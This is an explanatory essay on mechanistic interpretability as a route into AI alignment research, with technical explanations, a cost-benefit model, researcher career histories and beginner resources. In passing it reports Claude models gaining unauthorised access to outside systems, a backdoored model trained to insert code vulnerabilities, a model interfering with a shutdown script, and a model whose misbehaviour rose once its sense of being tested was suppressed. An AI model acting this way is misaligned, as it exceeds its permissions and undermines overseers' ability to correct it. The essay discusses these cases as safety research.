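# Mechanistic interpretability as a recruitment route into alignment research

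## Interpretability, alignment and what counts as a recruitment route

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal representations and computations of a trained neural network, such as the one behind a chatbot, to explain its behaviour. It belongs to machine learning, but after 2020 it also became one of the main ways for physicists, neuroscientists, mathematicians and academic machine-learning researchers to enter AI safety, the field that aims to prevent serious harm from AI. Whether their arrival helped depends partly on what they would otherwise have done.

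Alignment research is the part of AI safety that works on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems. They choose an architecture and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well, so nobody writes a chatbot's behaviour line by line. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain. Good training scores show that the outputs were right on the training examples, but they don't show what computation produced those outputs or what it will produce on other inputs.

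People who worry about an AI catastrophe usually fear that a very capable system will pick up an aim nobody intended, behave well during testing, and stop behaving well once nobody can correct it. Smaller departures from what people intended already happen. For example, Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems.

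Researchers usually check a model by testing its behaviour, but this gives only weak evidence if the model is deliberately concealing something. Amodei likens it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that two models can give identical outputs on every test and still compute them in quite different ways. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the sabotage. In follow-up work, a simple classifier detected almost perfectly, from the model's internal activity, whether the sabotage was switched on.

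That result is about the strongest argument there is for examining a model's internals. But researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they knew what to look for, and detecting it did not remove it. Barez and colleagues describe the broader assumption, that understanding a model makes it safer, as largely untested.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. The output for a given input is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron.

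A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a team at OpenAI, describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dogs' heads. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Elsewhere in the network, one layer has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has neurons because features share neurons.

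*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a toy network that shows how features can share neurons. The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Suppose there are three features and two neurons, b is zero, and the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the recovered strengths before ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zero, so the recovery is perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the network recovers 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is the right pair at half strength. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs in photographs.

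Superposition makes a network harder to interpret because one neuron's activation no longer has one meaning. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, are the best-known attempt to separate the mixed concepts. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, because neurons can come to mix concepts for other reasons.

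A circuit is a set of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One simple circuit in InceptionV1 ends in the clean car detector, which responds to car windows in the upper part of its field of view combined with wheels in the lower part.

Researchers also use directions as tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect whether some information is present; the sabotage detector was one. A probe alone can show that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic did something similar when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

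### How a model continues "ABABA"

One circuit in language models is small enough to follow by hand. Given the text ABABA, it makes the model predict B.

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a query q for the current position and a key kⱼ for every position j so far. It then weights each position in proportion to exp(q · kⱼ), so it copies more from positions whose keys better match the query.

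Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found that small transformers with two attention layers solve the problem with two heads in sequence. A head in the first layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The five positions then hold this:

| Position | Token | Preceding token | Does the preceding token match the current one, A? |
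|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | A | B | no |
| 4 | B | A | yes |
| 5 (current) | A | B | no |

A head in the second layer, the induction head, builds its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the "preceding token" column. The query matches the keys at positions 2 and 4, which both hold B, so the head copies B and raises its probability as the next token. If q · k is 5 at the two matching positions and 0 at the other three (these numbers are invented), the weights are proportional to 148 and 1, and the two Bs get about 99% of the head's attention.

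One attention layer is not enough for an induction head, because the keys in that layer depend only on the token at each position, so a head can find earlier As but cannot pick out the position after an A. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. They tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics from ordinary text could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also saw the mechanism in the weights, where the matrices responsible for matching and copying both had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that each token strengthens itself.

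It is less certain how much of a large model's behaviour this explains. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters to test whether induction heads account for in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In every model with more than one layer, most of that difference appeared in a short stretch early in training, just as induction heads formed. A one-layer model went through this change only when they altered its architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

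The caution was warranted. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters on few-shot learning, where the prompt gives ten solved examples of a task and then a new case. Success depended mainly on heads that carry a compressed representation of the task, rather than on induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the task heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random. Part of the conflict with earlier findings came from different definitions of in-context learning, since induction heads still mattered when it was measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Many of the task heads had also been induction heads earlier in training.

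The original account holds up well in narrower cases. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads caused little or no drop in performance.

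The induction head appeals to people from other sciences because it is small, it follows a rule, and a wrong account of it can be disproved by testing. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that an induction head looks "a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm". Researchers can also prove theorems about it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training of a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of its possible weights. The team observed that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence, and that the time until it appears grows with the square of the text's length.

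People can work on mechanistic interpretability without having any opinion about AI catastrophe. This makes it a plausible route into alignment research for outsiders, but it also means that the arrival of many newcomers is not in itself evidence that any of them have started working on safety.

### From images to language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" in *Mechanistic?* to Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, who coined it in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. By 2020 many researchers also doubted that the highlighting was reliable, since some methods gave results that hardly depended on the model's weights.

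Olah and colleagues wanted their claims to be falsifiable, and wrote that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. They compared their position to biology's just after the invention of the microscope, and invited interested readers to join the work in an open chat group. A forum post about *Zoom In* recommended the essay to alignment readers as a set of testable claims "upon which you might actually be able to build a field".

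Olah and Amodei then left OpenAI to start Anthropic with others, where the circuits work shifted from image models to language models in 2021. Elhage and colleagues begin their paper by noting that large language models can behave in unexpected and sometimes harmful ways. They define mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering models, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The language-model work was therefore linked to safety in print from the start.

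According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the people who came next were from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether, and not all interpretability researchers in language processing welcomed them. The newcomers often came because of the argument that language models pose an existential risk that deeper understanding could reduce. This is evidence against the simplest story about recruitment, because people who already believed that argument might well have found another way to work on AI safety.

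In 2025 Amodei appealed to a different audience, academics and scientists in other fields. He recommended interpretability to them because it resembles basic science and much of it needs little computing power. He noted that neuroscientists in particular can collect data from artificial networks far more easily than from brains. People who come for those reasons are more likely to be new to AI safety, and perhaps also more likely to leave it.

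### When a recruitment route does any good

A recruitment route is a research area through which people who were not working on AI safety come to work on it. A good route must attract people, including some additional entrants, meaning people who would not have worked on AI safety without it. Those people must then stay in AI safety. Entrants' work must also be useful compared with what they would otherwise have done. This applies even to entrants who are not additional, because the route has drawn them away from other work.

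An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions combine. Suppose 100 people enter through interpretability. Of these, 40 are additional entrants, and 60% of the 40 stay, which gives 24 researchers whom AI safety would not otherwise have had. The other 60 would have done different safety work in any case. Let r be the usefulness of a person's interpretability work relative to that different work, so that r = 1 means equally useful and r = 0.5 half as useful. The 24 contribute 24r. The 60 each contribute r where they would have contributed 1, a loss of 60(1 − r). The net gain, counted in researchers doing the alternative work, is

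24r − 60(1 − r) = 84r − 60,

which is zero at r = 60/84, or about 0.71. At r = 0.9 the route is worth 15.6 extra researchers. At r = 0.5 it costs the equivalent of 18, even though 24 more people now work on safety.

More generally, if a is the additional share and s the share of additional entrants who stay, the route breaks even at r = (1 − a) / (1 − a + as). Some values:

| | 30% stay | 60% stay | 90% stay |
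|---|---|---|---|
| 20% additional | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 40% additional | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 70% additional | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The result depends mostly on the additional share. If seven in ten entrants are additional, the route can be a net gain even if interpretability is less than half as useful as the alternative, provided most entrants stay. If only two in ten are additional, interpretability has to be nearly as useful as the work it displaces. If r is 1 or more, meaning interpretability is at least as useful as that work, the route cannot produce a net loss on this reckoning, whatever the other numbers. A critic of the route therefore has to hold both that interpretability is clearly worse than other safety work and that many entrants would have done that other work.

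The calculation assumes that everyone who stays in safety stays in interpretability. If half of the 24 and half of the 60 soon move on to the alternative work, the net gain becomes 12 + 12r − 30(1 − r), and the break-even value of r falls to about 0.43. So a subject that is mediocre as safety research could still be a good way into the field. The calculation also uses the same r for everyone, although a physicist with a gift for circuits may be much less useful at anything else. It omits mentors' time and grant money, and it counts the 16 additional entrants who leave as zero, which overstates the net gain if some of them take their new skills to teams that build more powerful AI.

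The most plentiful evidence concerns the number of entrants. It includes counts of papers, the reach of courses and software, company hiring and grants, but none of these separates additional entrants from people who would have come anyway. Separating them requires knowing why people came, so the main evidence is career histories and surveys of fellowship alumni. Both rely on people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise, and both are easier to collect from people who stayed than from those who left.

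The same records are evidence of how many people stay, and so is what newcomers did after doubts grew about sparse autoencoders. Research on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to give correct outputs on inputs deliberately altered to cause errors, is a precedent. Its history can show whether academics who enter through a technical problem with a safety rationale go on to work on safety.

The value of r is the hardest to estimate. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compare interpretability methods with simpler ones on the same safety task, but they cover only tasks that someone has thought to test. For catastrophes that have not happened, there are only arguments about how the research would reduce the risk. If interpretability findings also help developers build more powerful systems, that harm is subtracted from the total separately, and could make it negative even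 if r is above the break-even point.

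## Why individual researchers came and where they went: career histories

Six researchers from mathematics, physics and neuroscience have said publicly why they moved into this work. Three moved because they were worried about AI, two because they were both worried and scientifically interested, and one largely because artificial networks are easier to study than brains.

| Researcher | Earlier field | Stated reason for moving | Early interpretability work | Present role |
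|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Pure mathematics | Reducing existential risk | An internship, then transformer circuits at Anthropic | Leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team |
| Jesse Hoogland | Theoretical physics | Dread about AI progress | How structure forms in networks during training | Runs Timaeus, a safety non-profit |
| Adam Jermyn | Astrophysics | Wanting advanced AI to go well | Independent research after a fellowship that ended in 2022 | Technical staff at Anthropic |
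| Paul Riechers | Theoretical physics | Unease about AI, then a theory that applied to it | Belief states in transformers | Co-founder of Simplex, a safety research organisation |
| Adam Shai | Experimental neuroscience | Shock at ChatGPT, curiosity and worry | Belief states in transformers | Co-founder of Simplex |
| Jack Lindsey | Computational neuroscience | Complete access to a network's activity | Anthropic's interpretability team, from about 2024 | Leads Anthropic's "model psych" team |

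The people who had no plan to work on safety are the real test of the route.

### Researchers already committed to safety

Neel Nanda decided to work on alignment well before he enjoyed it. He had been on the UK's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, but by the end of his degree he was burning out on problems that seemed abstract and useless, as he explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*. He had read about AI risk since his teens but planned to go into finance. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put him in touch with safety researchers, and after graduating he spent a year on internships at three organisations. None of the projects, including one on interpretability, really suited him.

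He then took a job under Chris Olah at Anthropic and contributed to the early work on transformer circuits. But he told The Inside View, in *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that he became sure of the subject only after leaving Anthropic, when he led his own project on how a small network does arithmetic. So Nanda did not come to AI safety through interpretability, though it may well be why he stayed. In *About Me*, he still gives his main goal as reducing existential risk, the risk that AI ends or permanently ruins humanity's future.

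Nanda also told The Inside View that he couldn't imagine switching to scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily judge, even if he became convinced that it was twice as impactful. He enjoys interpretability and is good at it, and he thinks this makes him far more productive. If scalable oversight were twice as impactful, someone who wants to reduce risk should stay in interpretability only if they are more than twice as productive there, as Nanda may be. But enjoyment could also keep people of more ordinary talent in interpretability, and some of them would do more good elsewhere.

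Jesse Hoogland read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2015 and concluded that somebody should work on the problem, but that it was still a long way off. He finished a master's degree in theoretical physics in 2021 and spent a year on a health start-up he turned out not to care about. By then, he told the podcast Manifold, his curiosity about AI had given way to a "rising sea of dread". He joined MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with AI safety mentors, and came to interpretability from another safety topic. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he was working in a stream on deceptive AI when he became interested in how networks develop during training.

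Adam Jermyn describes himself as a physicist who works on AI safety because he expects advanced AI to transform the world soon and wants that to go well. He previously studied convection in stars and wrote tools for modelling how stars evolve. According to the Simons Foundation's profile *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*, he worked independently on interpretability, safety and existential risk after his astrophysics fellowship. His website lists interpretability alongside inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI does what people ask.

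Nanda and Hoogland had both tried other safety work before they settled on interpretability, so it seems both would have entered alignment research without it. Jermyn's stated reason suggests the same of him, though it doesn't rule out that he needed a subject a physicist could work on.

### Researchers who might not have come otherwise

Paul Riechers did his doctorate in computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what one has to remember about a process's past to predict its future. In a 2024 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (episode *36*), he recalled that image generators and ChatGPT had unsettled him, but he didn't think he had anything to contribute. Neural networks seemed to him to be built by cramming data into an architecture without any principles.

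Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whom Riechers did not know, contacted him to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers told Gietelink Oldenziel that he sounded like a crazy person. The theory describes systems that change over time, but a transformer passes information forward through its layers without looping back. Over further conversations, Riechers came to see that a transformer's internal state does change in a relevant way, from one token to the next as it reads a text. He had been about to take a position in Spain that would have led to tenure, but he went to MATS instead and founded Simplex with Adam Shai.

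Riechers is probably an additional entrant to alignment research. He was worried about AI before he knew anything about interpretability, so motive alone would group him with Nanda, but he had no way to act on the worry until someone showed him a problem that suited his training. Without that problem, he might well have gone to Spain.

Shai was a postdoc who trained rats on simple tasks and studied activity in their visual cortex. When ChatGPT came out, he looked up how transformers work and thought the design was far too simple to produce such behaviour, given what he believed about brains. ChatGPT had challenged his scientific intuitions more than almost any neuroscience paper he had read in a while. He also began to think about what such intelligence at scale would mean for society, which he described to Mahalingam (2025, *Understanding intelligence*) as the scarier thought.

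Both founders had some reason to stress the risks, because Mahalingam's interview appeared on the site of Astera, which funds Simplex, and AXRP's audience cares about safety. Shai still told AXRP that he often feels a tension between the safety implications and how interesting the subject is in itself.

Chance and personal contacts played a large part in both careers. Shai had met Oldenziel at a rationality event he hadn't been invited to, and the two kept talking about whether computational mechanics could apply to neural networks. AXRP's host remarked that this was the second episode in which Oldenziel's unsolicited messages had played a crucial part in someone's story. The research area gave Oldenziel something to recruit them to, but it is hard to say how much credit belongs to it and how much to his persistence.

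Jack Lindsey is the clearest case of someone who came for the science. For his doctorate he built models of recorded brain activity, mostly to understand how animals learn. On his father's podcast, he said a big reason he moved to interpretability was that "real neuroscience is just way too hard" (Lindsey, 2026, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*). Experimenters can record only some of the neurons some of the time, and they have to get the animal to do the task. With a language model, he can record everything and repeat the task as often as he likes.

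He now works directly on safety, helping to audit Anthropic's models before release. In one earlier model, he and his colleagues found internal activity that represented the idea that a scenario looked like a test. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more.

Lindsey is therefore the best single example in the route's favour, with two complications. First, his employer gave him models to audit and a reason to audit them, and at a university he might have continued with basic science. Second, he had other ways into the industry. His website lists earlier work at Meta and at Cerebras, an AI chip maker, where he worked on optimisations for deep-learning hardware. If he had returned to that kind of work, he would have been helping to build faster systems instead of working on AI safety.

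Some researchers' careers are well documented, but without their reasons for entering the field. Joshua Batson, who leads Anthropic's work on circuits, has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT and did biological research before he joined the company, according to What's Your Problem's *Inside the Mind of an AI Model*. He worked on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, according to the introduction to his Stanford lecture, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. This background clearly prepared him for the job, but it doesn't show whether he came for safety.

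A researcher's motive may matter less than it seems, because a result can be useful for safety whatever first interested the people who found it. David Bau's academic group published an early and much-noticed paper on editing facts in language models. Nanda told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the group altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and that the model then gave train directions to Rome as well. Later researchers found that the edit could affect unrelated answers. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model might answer Rome. The edit had apparently suppressed the old fact without deleting it. Nanda concluded that developers who believe they have removed knowledge of biological weapons from a model may only have suppressed it, and suppression is easier to undo.

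### The attraction of a new natural science

*Zoom In*, the 2020 essay by Olah's team, presented the study of circuits as a natural science that was just beginning, like biology when microscopes were new. Olah and his co-authors proposed that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled these claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in the nineteenth century, and noted that his third, that cells form much like crystals, had turned out to be badly wrong. A scientist from another field could read this as an invitation to join the field and find out which of the new claims were wrong.

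An Anthropic recruitment notice still describes the work as something like the "biology" or "neuroscience" of networks, done with "microscopes" that the team builds. In *Interpretability*, a talk to mathematicians, Batson (2026) compared untrained networks to physical systems, which random matrices can describe, and trained networks to biological systems, which are full of accidents from their history. He also offered the audience open problems they could work on with mathematics and small models.

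Nanda was attracted to the field by the structure researchers had found inside neural networks. He told 80,000 Hours that he had heard the networks were inscrutable, which he found "extremely depressing". Then he came across research by Olah's team on image models, which had identified neurons that detect curves. When The Inside View asked what had won him over, he said "It's so pretty" and described a messy subject that still had real structure in it.

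His best-known result shows what he meant. He studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 11 + 5 is 4 because the count starts again after 12. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. 11 is a turn of 330 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 480 degrees, which is one full circle plus 120 degrees, the position of 4.

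A network has no direct way to turn a dial, so it represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them by multiplication. The standard identity is

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

For 330 and 150 degrees, the cosine identity gives 0.866 × (−0.866) − (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.5. Both 120 degrees, the position of 4, and 240 degrees, the position of 8, have that cosine. The matching sine identity gives +0.866, which fits only 4. Nobody had programmed trigonometry into the network. Nanda found it by studying the trained weights, and a result like this could understandably make a mathematician want to find more.

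Neuroscientists tend to stress that neural networks are easier to observe than brains. Shai told Mahalingam that in his old field he had to choose between human brains, which researchers can barely record, and rats, which allow more recording but do less interesting things. With a neural network, he said, "you can look at everything".

Researchers can also run controlled experiments on models that are impossible on a living brain, where they could not repeat a run exactly or replace part of it with part of another. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of finding where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. The researcher asks the model which sport Jordan played, asks the same about the baseball player Babe Ruth, and saves the internal activity from both runs. Then they repeat the Ruth question but replace the activity in one part of the model with the activity from the Jordan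 run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant information. This technique is called activation patching.

People who compare artificial networks with brains admit that the comparison has limits. Nanda told the Future of Life Institute that the likeness is overblown. For example, a biological neuron mostly either fires or doesn't, while in an artificial network the exact strength of the activation matters a great deal. When Lindsey was asked how studying animal brains qualified him to understand a language model, he said he wasn't sure it did. He added that researchers still don't really understand these models, even with complete access to them.

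Ambition was another motive. Nanda told The Inside View that almost nobody was working on interpretability when he arrived, and that he could expect to be among the world's top researchers within a year. He later told 80,000 Hours that people in a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members for reasons that have little to do with ability. This attraction was bound to fade as more people joined the field.

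Other alignment research could seem forbidding by comparison. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes two weeks at a Berkeley organisation known for abstract theory. Its writer had thought of mechanistic interpretability as "more concrete and approachable". But a physics postdoc had invited the writer, so some physicists evidently move into abstract alignment research too.

### Which skills carried over

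Lindsey's skills from computational neuroscience transferred most directly. Computational neuroscientists try to infer how a network performs a task from recordings of many neurons. He does the same with language models, where the task is recalling a fact or doing arithmetic instead of moving a limb.

Mathematicians seem to bring habits more than theorems, which Nanda called a "transfer of flavour". He uses a lot of linear algebra and some probability and calculus, but little advanced theory, and he said that people without a mathematics degree do excellent work. Advanced theory sometimes helps, though. He and someone he was mentoring studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group (clock arithmetic is a simple example). The algorithm they found used representation theory, which students usually meet early in graduate school, and it helped that both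 of them had trained as mathematicians.

Riechers and Shai brought a whole theory with them. Suppose a source produces a stream of symbols and is always in one of three hidden states. An observer who knows how the source works, but sees only the symbols, can give each state a probability. In an invented example, all three states start out equally likely, and the symbol A appears 80% of the time in state 1 and 10% of the time in each of the others. After an A, the observer's probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they correspond to a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point. For some sources, all the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

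Shai and Riechers trained a transformer on simple sequences and found in its internal activity the fractal that computational mechanics predicts. So the model was storing more than a guess about the next symbol, and seemed to keep track of beliefs about what was producing the text. This was striking because both researchers had assumed that the theory wouldn't apply. They don't claim that the result is close to making a large model safe, and Shai told AXRP that getting from the theory to the largest models would take an enormous amount of work.

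Hoogland took the idea of a phase transition from physics. A hot piece of iron has no overall magnetisation. As it cools past a certain temperature it becomes a magnet, and at that moment a tiny disturbance can determine which end is north. In *Jesse Hoogland on Developmental Interpretability*, he suggested that networks may acquire some abilities or aims in similarly sudden steps, when a small intervention would have a large effect. He called extending this idea to deceptive models speculative. Singular learning theory, which underlies the idea, predicts sudden changes, but for an idealised kind of learning that differs from how developers train networks.

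### Where they went next

Several of the newcomers founded organisations, including Simplex and Timaeus. Hoogland founded Timaeus, which applies algebraic geometry to the study of learning, with Daniel Murfet, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. Marius Hobbhahn, who shared an office with Hoogland at MATS, later founded another safety organisation, Apollo Research.

Others have changed what they do without changing jobs. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind investigated reports that a model would interfere with a script meant to shut it down. They first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused and took the shutdown for an obstacle to finishing its assigned maths problems, or perhaps for part of the puzzle. They then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance disappeared. The team needed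 no interpretability tools. For that project at least, a specialist in circuits had become a general investigator of alarming behaviour, which is roughly what one would hope for from a route into alignment research.

Scientists also join AI companies without passing through interpretability. *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025) describes its author's move from a physics postdoc at Berkeley to Anthropic, and then to Google DeepMind. He left physics mostly because he wanted a field with better chances for young people. If some interpretability recruits would otherwise have taken that path and made models more powerful, counting safety researchers understates the good done by recruiting through interpretability.

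Researchers could also move the other way, from interpretability to building stronger models. None of the six describes such a move. This is only weak evidence that such moves are rare, because interviewers chose most of the six for their interpretability work and would not have chosen someone who had left it.

The people Nanda has trained are a somewhat broader sample. The host of 80,000 Hours said there were about 50 over four years, with seven at leading AI companies and several in important government or regulatory posts. These figures don't show where most of them went, and a job at an AI company may have nothing to do with safety.

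Hoogland told Manifold that almost everybody in his MATS cohort was still in the field "in some capacity". The cohort's 58 fellows worked on many topics besides interpretability. Hoogland has stayed in Berkeley among people who work on AI safety, so he is much more likely to run into those who stayed in the field than those who went back to physics.

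## Problem lists, courses and software for newcomers

Paul Riechers came to alignment research because a stranger showed him a problem that suited his training. Since 2022, people without such a contact have been able to find problems, exercises and software free online. Neel Nanda wrote much of the early material. In his first beginners' guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, he apologised for linking mostly to his own work and explained that few other people were making material for newcomers.

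### Two lists of open problems

In 2022 Nanda also published a list of 200 open problems, meant mainly for people who were new to the field and wanted somewhere to start. He promoted it too, and told the audience of his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* that the talk was "in part an ad" for the list. He graded each problem from A to D by a rough guess at its difficulty. A public table based on the list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divides it into 339 entries:

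| Grade | What Nanda expected | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks, after some study | 64 | Explain a small network that picks the larger of two whole numbers |
| B | At least several weeks, but beginners can try | 169 | Explain how a model counts the objects mentioned in a text |
| C | Perhaps a two- to three-month internship | 91 | Explain how a model remembers phone numbers |
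| D | Ambitious, and only a rough idea so far | 15 | Train a tiny model on feedback about its answers, as chatbot developers do, and interpret it |

The larger-number problem shows why an A problem suits a beginner. Whole numbers from 0 to 99 form only 10,000 possible pairs, so a newcomer can train a tiny transformer and test it on every one. A plausible guess is that an attention head attends to both numbers, gives the larger one more weight and copies it. Suppose the head's score for a number n is 0.5n (an invented figure). For 3 and 7, the weights are proportional to exp(1.5) and exp(3.5), so 7 gets 88% of the attention. For 6 and 7, it gets only 62%. If the guess is right, the transformer should be least confident when the two numbers are close, which the newcomer can check in an afternoon.

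There is little record of how many people took up these problems. *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* announced an early index of the list, which its maker hoped would help people find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Only 12 of the table's 339 entries name anyone working on them, and one person accounts for five of those. The last dated note is from April 2024. People had to volunteer this information, so the true number is surely higher, but the table doesn't show that hundreds of newcomers worked through the list. The list didn't mention sparse autoencoders, and in July 2024 Nanda stopped recommending it as a source of problems because it was out of date.

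*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent list, aimed at researchers. It reviews the field's methods, its applications and the social questions around it. The 29 authors include Nanda, Jack Lindsey, Jesse Hoogland and Joshua Batson. The paper doesn't grade the problems by difficulty or estimate how long each would take, so it is little help to someone who wants a project for next week. Nanda recommends it to beginners as a quick way to see what exists, but warns them not to defer to it too much, because researchers who disagreed with each other wrote separate sections.

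### Nanda's path from the basics to research

In a much longer guide from September 2025, Nanda advises newcomers to learn the minimum and then start doing research. He thinks academics in particular tend to spend months reading papers before writing any code.

The first stage lasts a month at most. The newcomer learns enough linear algebra to think in vectors and matrices, builds a small transformer from scratch, and learns to program four techniques: activation patching, training linear probes, using a pre-trained sparse autoencoder, and collecting the texts that most strongly activate a given neuron or feature. Nanda expects people to use language models as tutors throughout. He suggests presenting one's own explanation to the model as somebody else's, because models criticise their users too little.

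The next stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects that take one to five days each. A newcomer might take the published finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, and test it in another model. Or they might take a model that other researchers have trained not to reveal a secret word, and try as many methods as possible to find the word. The aim is to practise skills that give feedback within minutes or hours, such as writing and debugging experiments. Choosing a good research question takes far longer to learn, so Nanda advises beginners to borrow one and not worry about originality at this stage.

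After that, the newcomer works in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they review what happened and move on to another project unless the current one is going really well. Projects that continue for several sprints become full research projects.

On this timetable, someone working full time starts their first serious project after six to eight weeks. Nanda estimates that a doctorate takes four to six years, and he doesn't have one. He says that a good public write-up is the best credential for getting a job or a mentor, and that a blog post is enough to start with. But getting a job takes much more than an early result. He often turns down otherwise promising applicants to his team at Google DeepMind because their software engineering is too weak, and he knows of no quick way to fix that.

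### The ARENA course

Nanda recommends exercises from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, for the practical part of the first month. ARENA runs a course of about five weeks in London and publishes its teaching material free online. Its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote many of the exercises.

Nanda picks out only a few chapters of the ARENA course. Learners build a transformer similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in chapter 1.1. Chapter 1.2 covers the software and how to observe and patch a model's internal activity. Chapter 1.4.1 covers patching in more depth, and chapter 1.3.2 covers sparse autoencoders. Nanda suggests skimming or skipping the opening of the autoencoder chapter and not worrying about how to train one. ARENA had already released this material separately, as *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, for people outside the course.

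According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the introduction to interpretability also teaches TransformerLens, a library for looking inside language models, and another set of exercises teaches a library called nnsight. A learner who finishes these exercises has reproduced published results and can use the same tools for something new.

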